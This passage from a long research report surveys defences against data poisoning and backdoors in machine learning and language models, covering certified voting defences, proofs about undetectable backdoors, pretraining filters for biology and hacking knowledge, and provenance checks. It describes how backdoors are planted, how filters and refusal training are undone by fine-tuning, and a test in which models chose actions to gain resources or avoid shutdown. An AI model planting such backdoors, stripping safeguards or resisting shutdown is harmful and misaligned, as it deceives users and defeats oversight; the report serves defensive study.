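*ρ* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

insertions or removals. Here *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up, and 0 if it would go to the leader.

Suppose 1,000 models, trained on separate parts of a recipe collection, vote on a spice for a biscuit. Cinnamon gets 620 votes, ginger 300 and nutmeg 80. In the worst case, each recipe an attacker inserts switches one model's vote from cinnamon to ginger, so 160 insertions leave the two tied at 460. Cinnamon therefore survives 160 insertions if it wins ties and 159 if it doesn't. Altering an existing recipe counts as a removal plus an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part, so cinnamon survives only about 80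 alterations.

The proof assumes that every poisoned example takes complete control of a model and that no two land in the same part, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the data, the hash function and the training procedure. The developer can calculate the certificate from data that may already be poisoned, whereas the 2017 bound on outlier removal requires clean data. If the collection already contains 159 planted recipes and the vote is 620 to 300 for cinnamon, models trained without those recipes would also have chosen cinnamon.

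The guarantee also covers questions that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already work on models trained on clean data.

### What the certificates were worth

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer.

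| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified insertions or removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
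| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, because even a unanimous vote changes once half the models switch. More parts raise that limit but leave each model with less data. A model can learn something useful from 20 images of digits, but photographs are harder. The best certificate for photographs covers nine planted images, whereas Tran and colleagues used 250 to plant a backdoor in the same dataset. The vote might also withstand 250, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

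Levine and Feizi got much larger certificates when they assumed that an attacker could change only the labels. Each model could then train on all the images without labels, and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, the models' vote classified 89% of photographs correctly, and half of the images were certified against 392 false labels. The general method therefore seems to be weak mainly because each model gets too little data. A developer who collects text from the web can't fix this the same way, because the text itself may be poisoned.

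Later versions share examples between models to make better use of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each example to several models in a fixed pattern that keeps the guarantee exact. Bagging trains the models on random, overlapping samples and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

### Why developers don't pretrain this way

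To guarantee protection against 250 planted documents, the number that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, a developer would have to split the training data into at least 500 parts. That minimum assumes that the models, each trained on one part, vote unanimously. Splitting Olmo 3's six trillion tokens this way would give each model 12 billion, about the right amount for a model with 600 million parameters. A guarantee against 10,000 documents would take 20,000 parts of 300 million tokens each. Voting can average out small models' mistakes, but it can't give them abilities that none of them has.

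Training needn't take more compute in total, because the parts add up to the original corpus. But producing each answer takes more, because every model has to run.

The developer would also have to change how they prepare the data. If they removed near-copies across the whole corpus, one planted document could cause the removal of honest documents in other parts, and the proof would fail. To avoid this kind of dependence between parts, Levine and Feizi calculated even the pixel-rescaling constants separately for each part.

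Voting is also harder to apply to open-ended text. Models that produce the same recipe will word it differently, so a vote on whole answers may have no clear winner. Voting on one token at a time avoids this, but changing an early token changes the context for all the later ones, and the original certificate doesn't account for that.

### Certificates for generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two guarantees. Stability means that poison can't change the text at all, and validity means that it can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. In the spice vote, changing the answer to nutmeg takes more poison than changing it to something else. About 160 insertions could replace cinnamon with ginger, but a nutmeg merchant would need about 270 to bring cinnamon down to 350 votes and nutmeg up to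 the same number.

For longer text, all the models vote on a token, add the winner to the text and vote on the next one. The passage is only as secure as its least secure token. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster but splits the vote more.

The method worked best when there were few possible answers. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters, each on 100 examples, to choose among 150 software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to change the result of the vote. The vote gave the correct tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, and a certified choice can still be wrong. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one processor, although running the copies in parallel would remove the delay.

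All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, which probably helps explain why they agreed so often after so few examples. They would also share any poison from its pretraining data, which the certificate doesn't cover.

Guarantees for open-ended answers were much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's preference data into 20 parts and trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of tokens the certificate covered, as a range over the three models. In the run-off version, the models choose between the two leading tokens.

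| Guarantee | Against 1 poisoned pair | Against 9 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No token changes, plain vote | 5.8 to 6.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| No token changes, run-off | 8.0 to 8.3 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| No specified harmful answer | 20.5 to 25.4 | 8.2 to 9.2 |

Nine pairs is a small budget, since Rando and Tramèr needed about 212 to corrupt a reward model. Voting also helped against a much larger attack, for which it gives no guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker used an attack from *PoisonBench* to poison 10% of the preference data, enough to put poisoned pairs in every part. The attack's success rate was up to 49% against a single model but stayed below 6% against the vote, perhaps because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs. The attack wasn't designed to defeat voting, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

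According to Ghitu and Wicker, earlier certificates for language models covered narrower problems, such as classifying text or answering from retrieved documents. Their own certificates cover fine-tuning and preference training, but not pretraining.

### The lethal dose

A cleverer vote may not improve these numbers much. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on every possible defence. Suppose the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to answer a certain question correctly, and the training set has *N* examples. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than about

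*N* / *n*

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. If a question takes 10,000 examples to learn, a training set of one million can tolerate something like 100 poisoned ones.

Intuitively, a random sample of *n* examples from such a dataset will contain about one poisoned example, so a learner can't count on getting enough data without any poison. Wang and colleagues proved the limit for three simplified problems. In one, the data consist of *m* unrelated facts that a model can only memorise. A learner needs about *m* examples before it is likely to see a particular fact. That fact appears about *N*/*m* times in the whole dataset, and an attacker who replaces those copies controls the answer.

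If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence. A developer can split *N* training examples into about *N*/*n* parts of *n* examples each, and the certificate grows in proportion to the number of parts. The remaining way to improve the certificate is to find models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by also training on automatically altered versions of the images. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the defence could provably withstand for photographs and more than tripled it for traffic signs.

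The limit applies to an attacker who wants to change one chosen answer. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this limit may overestimate attacks meant to make a model worse in general, because the same poison might not work on many questions at once.

Under the conjecture, a good defence should tolerate more poison as clean data grows. Extra clean text didn't protect Souly and colleagues' models, but those models had no defence, so that result is compatible with the conjecture. Facts that appear only a few times in a corpus would remain easy to poison under any defence.

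### When poison looks like a natural feature

Voting has the same problem with rare knowledge. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that Levine and Feizi's method assumes that the features a model needs appear in more examples than an attacker can plant, but many useful features are rarer than that. If only 150 teapot recipes recorded a real custom, they might not change the vote, just as 150 planted ones wouldn't.

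The same study shows how hard it is to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". But features that nobody planted can have a similar effect. Models trained on the original collection respond in much the same way to a tennis ball, and earlier work had found that adding antlers makes a model trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer".

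Since a filter can't separate the two without some assumption, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes one, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature after it has trained on exactly *k* other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is then

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the gain from one more example. If some natural feature were stronger than the backdoor, it would make a better trigger than the one the attacker planted. A filter based on this idea worked against a range of standard attacks. An attacker who knew about it could settle for a backdoor slightly weaker than some natural feature, and the filter would presumably delete honest examples instead.

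### Backdoors planted during training

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical test of a finished model will find a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it.

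One of their backdoors can be added to any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Someone who can only query the backdoored model has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the original.

Another backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the complete model and all its training data, though the proof covers only certain simple models. The company uses the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Any efficient test that found the backdoor would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently.

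Training-data filters can't help against this company, because the data are clean. But an attacker who only plants web pages doesn't control the training, as the company does. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, and cited the spectral signatures filter as one reason. Qi and colleagues evaded that filter in the same year, which weakens this reason. However, an undetectable backdoor would have to evade every efficient test, not just one filter.

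*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports their guess with a proof. The proof applies when the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. To plant the backdoor, the training procedure has to learn that rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

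Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule taken from a hard cryptographic problem, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

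This helps a developer who has already collected many examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident, but offers little to one who is filtering data before training and has no misbehaving model to study. Kaneko says that even full access to the model doesn't by itself provide representative triggers. The proof also doesn't cover poison whose text is optimised to carry the secret, so it seems not to apply to the method in *Winter Soldier*.

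### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their answer to undetectable backdoors with washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and relies on

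*x* + *y* = (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*).

The program calculates the two brackets and adds the results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the process with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

A similar method works for a model when the true answers lie close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input and extrapolates linearly from the model's answers there to estimate the answer at the input itself. The attacker may have corrupted the model's answers at and near that input, but most of the answers used will be good as long as the model is right about most random inputs, which the defender can check on a small sample. Repeating the process and taking the median estimate removes the effect of the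 bad answers. Small errors in the answers grow roughly in proportion to the number of features.

Goldwasser and colleagues have related methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes small decision trees. All of these methods work only if the true answers follow a known kind of pattern that the attacker can't control. Nobody knows of such a pattern for the right continuation of a piece of text. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

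### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study a defender who examines each input as it arrives. The attacker chooses a clean model and receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker then produces a backdoored model that gives a different answer from the clean model on the trigger, but differs from it on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

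With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about

1 − *c* × *d* × *ε*,

and never less than one half. Here *c* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this kind can label in every possible way. To win, the defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers. Most of the samples miss the backdoor, so the defender can compare the new models' majority answer with the suspect model's. This is close to Levine and Feizi's vote, except that the data come from the model. For large neural networks *d* is enormous, so the formula promises something only when the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs.

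A defender with limited computing power can still win if models of this kind are easy to learn from examples. Small decision trees allow an even faster defence, which checks whether the input ends up on an unusually deep branch. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits, which can represent any program of reasonable size. Their proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

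The game differs from data poisoning in two ways. The attacker in the game writes the backdoored model directly, and Kaneko argues that the barrier from obfuscation doesn't arise when an attacker can only plant labelled data. But a real poisoner chooses the trigger, while Christiano and colleagues have it chosen at random because the attacker would otherwise win too easily.

### The cryptographic assumptions in 2026

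The proofs that detection can fail assume that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved, and in 2026 some cryptography turned out to be weaker than people thought. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected systems, but they said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

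The signature-based backdoor therefore still works, because it can use any secure signature scheme and the NIST standards include several. The backdoor hidden in the random numbers relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the NIST standards rely on related problems, so the announcement gives no reason to doubt this backdoor either. The announcement mentions recent Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography only to say that the weaknesses are unrelated to them.

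Christiano and colleagues' result on circuits may be more vulnerable to quantum computers. Its proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, and the best-known construction of that, from 2021, relies partly on elliptic curves, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If that construction failed, the proof would need another one, but defenders would not gain a way to detect the backdoor.

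## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

An attacker usually targets a filtered model after it has been trained, so what they can do depends largely on how the developer releases it. If the developer only sells access, the attacker can write prompts and paste in documents. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download the model and fine-tune it on the missing subject.

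Most other safeguards are easy to remove from an open-weight model. Whoever holds the weights can delete the software that screens requests, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo the training that taught the model to refuse. Developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data in the hope that a model never trained on it will have no such knowledge for an attacker to recover.

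### Keeping biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each, including the relevant text for some models and leaving it out for others. In place of truly dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on fairly harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind, and a collection of 24,453 documents on the same subjects.

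Their filter has two stages. The first flags any page that contains at least two terms from a list that a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents. About 92% of pretraining documents pass without further checks, so this stage takes very little computing. The second stage is a small classifier that checks the flagged pages and clears the harmless ones, such as advice to cover a cough. It used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

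However, O'Brien and colleagues deleted everything the first stage flagged in the main pretraining corpus, 8.42% of the documents. They used the classifier only in one of two versions of the last 50 billion tokens, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. If the classifier was right and the main corpus is similar, about half of the text deleted from that corpus was harmless. They chose to delete too much rather than too little, and the models did no worse on general tests.

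The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. In a version of the test that hides the list of answers and checks which one the model finds most probable, the filtered models did no better than chance. When the models could see the answers, a post-training method called circuit breaking lowered scores further than the filter did. (Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.)

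Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. The researchers trained the models on the 24,453 documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards did. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon disabled circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

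Filtering pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using text that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, so a model with a search tool could presumably look up much of what the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented the models from doing well with the abstracts, but none of the defenses they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

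### Choosing a classifier

Anthropic's filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance score. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, which makes this a weaker test of filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

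They had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so to pick a classifier they had a language model write some and compared six methods on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag, came first with an F1 score of 0.96, which combines recall with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second stage after the small model. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the pretrained model's score on harmful knowledge, but filtering with both slightly raised it.

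Chen, Tucker and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the ones a model wrote for the comparison. Nobody was trying to deceive either classifier, but a recall figure measured on documents from outside the corpus can still mislead a developer.

A more precise filter can delete less text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the compute. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models, because unfiltered models gained more from the medical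 text as they grew.

### Eighty dollars of computing

Protein language models process chains of amino acids much as other language models process words. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data in case the models could help someone design a dangerous virus. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how well this filtering works and how hard it is to undo. The team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the database's entries.

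The filter mainly weakened predictions for viral proteins. Unfiltered models got much better at predicting how mutations affect proteins as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Models trained without viral proteins made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to the effect on any one family.

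Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), less than half a percent of the computing used in pretraining. That would cost $47 to $79 at the prices the researchers assumed. Restoring the model with 650 million parameters cost roughly $15, and the smallest ones cost a few cents each. If cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger than the largest would cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group, though nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

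### Why one filter looked durable and the other did not

When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted Stephen Casper, one of the paper's lead researchers, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That seems too strong, because someone who fine-tunes the model supplies that basis. The paper is more careful and acknowledges that 10,000 fine-tuning steps isn't very much, since anyone able to run 100 can run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

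The two attacks used similar amounts of compute. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about 13 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Protein models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| What the filter removed | 8.42% of pretraining documents | 4.8% of database entries |
| What the attacker trained on | 24,453 documents, twice over | The removed viral proteins |
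| Longest fine-tuning run | 305 million tokens | About 1.3 billion tokens |
| Computing | About 13 exaFLOPs | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to recover |

O'Brien and colleagues stopped slightly short of the amount of training that restored the largest protein model, which may explain part of the contrast between the two teams' results. Maiwald and colleagues describe the 10,000 steps as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models resisted that much training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost less than $100 today.

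The attackers also used different material. The protein team put back the sequences that the filter had removed. The attack on the language models used 305 million tokens of documents, counting repeats, while the filter had removed about 40 billion tokens, assuming the deleted documents were of average length. Much of the removed text was harmless, but some of it was probably background that makes the specialised papers easier to learn from.

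The tests probably matter too. One of the protein tests has the model fill gaps in additional viral proteins, the same task it was fine-tuned on. A language model trained on scientific papers has to answer exam questions about them, which takes a further step.

Even training on permitted data helped the protein models somewhat. Training on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins raised the filtered model's average correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, about 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's starting score. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so a gap remained. Training on Wikipedia articles had not helped the filtered language models, but those articles are much less related to biology than non-viral proteins are to viral ones.

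In practice, a filter's durability may depend on how much it costs to get the data. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, but the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that material on dangerous subjects could be even harder to put together. This suggests that a knowledge filter protects best when the removed text is scarce or hard to understand. If anyone can download the text in an afternoon, the filter adds perhaps a hundred dollars to the cost of misusing a model of this size. The cost of data doesn't explain why the two experiments differed, because the attacker got the data free in both.

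### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the idea to a model close to the best available. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that its new model got steadily better at breaking into software during post-training, and traced this to security material in the training data and practice tasks. It removed that material before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

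Moonshot then published results with and without the filter, which few developers do. On its own test of exploiting real, recently disclosed software flaws, a version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filter therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

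Applying the filter late must have limited its effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it had already learned from whatever security material was in K3's original corpus. But filtering earlier might not have changed the result much. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding programs, which a coding model has to do well. Biology questions like those in WMDP depend more on particular facts, which a developer can remove without making the model useless for anything else.

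*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid open weights that push the limits of hacking ability. This goal falls short of making the model harmless and is much easier than preventing misuse, and the filter met it. On Moonshot's internal benchmark, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, and the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. Outsiders can test the released model, but Maier points out that they can't check the comparison because the benchmark is internal.

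### Filtering text about AI

Developers might also filter to change how a model behaves. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, hoping that a model that hasn't read them would be less able and less inclined to do so. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered more broadly. They used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent beings, from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. In other runs, they kept all the data and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, which made up about 1% of the tokens.

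The models then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in some situation. Each question offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, which would typically help the assistant gain resources or avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

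| Training data | Situations that the synthetic documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model chose it nearly that often, so it's hard to say that web text had taught it to misbehave. It seems to have favored the acceptable action only slightly, and removing text about AI strengthened that preference. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones.

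Part of the difference remained after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered one. Oddly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target a behaviour the model already represents clearly. All of these figures come from multiple-choice answers, and a model might act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

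O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar view from experiments with toxic text. Filtering out such text didn't make models consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, and works badly for tendencies, which take no special knowledge. For example, a model can be rude without having read insults. Models can also pick up traits from data on unrelated subjects, as the experiments with number lists showed, and a blocklist of words about AI wouldn't remove that data.

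Filtering could also affect refusals, because a model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it. Earlier work on toxic text found that heavy filtering made this recognition harder. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where models that had never learned the subject generalised better from refusal training than unfiltered models did. That fits the distinction between facts and tendencies, though one experiment on a harmless subject doesn't settle the question.

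### Which misses a developer can afford

A filter can miss a fair number of documents on a dangerous subject and still keep a model from learning the subject well. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 such documents, spread evenly over 1,000 facts. A filter with 95% recall leaves 5,000 documents, or about five per fact instead of a hundred, and the model will probably learn the subject poorly. But if an attacker plants 5,000 documents that all teach one behaviour, the same recall leaves 250, which is as many as it took to plant the gibberish backdoor.

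Poisoned documents work together because an attacker wrote them to. The documents a knowledge filter misses are the ones it happened to misjudge, and their honest writers did not plan to repeat the same lesson. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if the developer sets a stricter threshold and accepts losing more of the harmless text. A stricter threshold is much less reliable against poison, because an adaptive attacker can write documents that score well below it.

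A filter's misses may not be roughly random, although the more reassuring version of this argument assumes they are. A filter that misjudges one document will probably misjudge others like it, so a fact that appears mainly in such documents could survive filtering almost intact. Models also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which was trained on English pages, picked up basic French from the occasional quoted phrase.

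Whether filtering works also depends on what makes the knowledge dangerous. If a project takes broad competence in a field, thinning out the text on that field should help, and five documents per fact may be too few to provide that competence. But if the project lacks only one detail, a single clear document could be enough, at least for a large model that memorizes rare text well. A WMDP-Bio score is an average over many questions, so a model could score near chance and still correctly answer the one question that matters.

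None of these experiments tested a hazard filter on text written to evade it. They used ordinary documents, and Anthropic's also used plain examples written by a model. The filters' recall against an author trying to evade them is therefore unknown, and the record of filters for poisoned data and insecure code gives little reason to expect it to be high.

Someone who writes dangerous text to get past the filter would need an unusual motive. Anyone who can write the missing text already has the knowledge, and anyone with the text and an open-weight model can fine-tune the model directly. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants to spread dangerous knowledge to strangers through a model whose weights they can't change, though they could also just publish the text where a model with a search tool would find it. This attack is probably less pressing than a planted backdoor, but a developer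 who has to deal with it can no longer assume that the filter's misses are scattered at random.

### Publishing the filter

O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, and the unfiltered model in *Alignment Pretraining* started from one of theirs. Anyone who doubts the 10,000-step result can download a filtered model and train it for 20,000 steps. Outsiders who have the filter can run it on their own documents and count what it misses, which can reveal gaps its designers didn't think of.

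Companies disclose much less. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, especially on biosecurity. That statement isn't enough to estimate how much the filter caught or how much difference it made. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could afford this kind of research but say very little about their pretraining because of concerns about competition and copyright.

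Secrecy matters less for a filter that removes dangerous knowledge than for one that removes poisoned data. An attacker who can read a poison filter can write data that passes it, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to teach it the missing knowledge doesn't need to know which words were on the blocklist. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attacker trained on the same documents that the blocklist came from, so the measured resistance didn't depend on secrecy.

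A better argument for withholding some materials is that a classifier built to find hazardous text for removal can also be used to collect it, and good data may be the most expensive thing an attacker needs. A list of deleted documents would help an attacker even more. Maiwald and colleagues published their methods and cost estimates but withheld the model weights, the removed data and the fine-tuning code. This makes their result harder to repeat, but for proteins it can't delay a capable attacker for long because the sequences are public.

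A developer can publish a lot about its filter without releasing the classifier. Scores with and without the filter, which Moonshot published, are better evidence of the protection than a description of the rules. They would be more useful if the developer also reported the same scores after fine-tuning and let a few outside evaluators test the unfiltered version, which the public never sees.

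## Checks that do not depend on reading the data

A developer who can't recognise poisoned data by reading it can still check who supplied it and test the model after training. Both checks could work on poison that looks exactly like clean text.

### Who supplied the data

The simplest form of provenance is to use only data from a list of trusted sources. A publisher can also sign a dataset with a secret key, so that anyone can check that the file came from the holder of that key and hasn't changed since. The hashes for image datasets serve a similar purpose. A lineage record lists where each part of a dataset came from and what each processing step did to it. This is especially useful after an attack, because if one document turns out to be poison, the developer can delete everything else from the same contributor without having to recognise any of it as poison.

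A developer who accepted only text from identified contributors would lose most of the text used in pretraining, because nearly all of a corpus like Olmo 3's comes from Common Crawl and nobody knows who wrote most of it. The developer would have to train on a small part of the rest or buy a lot of text. The method is far more practical in post-training, where a dataset may have only tens of thousands of examples and a company can hire people to write them. But many developers download these datasets too. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned model files can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

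A trusted source can also carry poison if an attacker breaks into it. In November 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft software package on PyPI, a public index of Python packages, stole users' login credentials. This was ordinary malware, unrelated to training data, but a dataset on a public hub is open to the same kind of attack, and a signature doesn't help if the attacker has the signing key.

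An honest publisher may also not know that a dataset is poisoned. They could generate fine-tuning data with a model that has a hidden bias, check the data carefully, sign it and publish it, and every record of its origin would be accurate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and lineage records make a system more transparent but don't establish that it behaves safely.

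Records about training data also don't cover later changes to the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons in a capable agent model can plant a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique requires no retraining. Perfect provenance records and a perfect data filter would miss such an edit. A signature on the finished weights would reveal it if the attacker made the edit after the developer signed them. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could detect the unusual edits by examining the weights.

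### Questioning the finished model

Draganov and colleagues also audited the models they had trained on data from two versions of the Phantom Transfer attack. In the standard version, the model always favours Ronald Reagan. In the backdoored version, it favours Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan.

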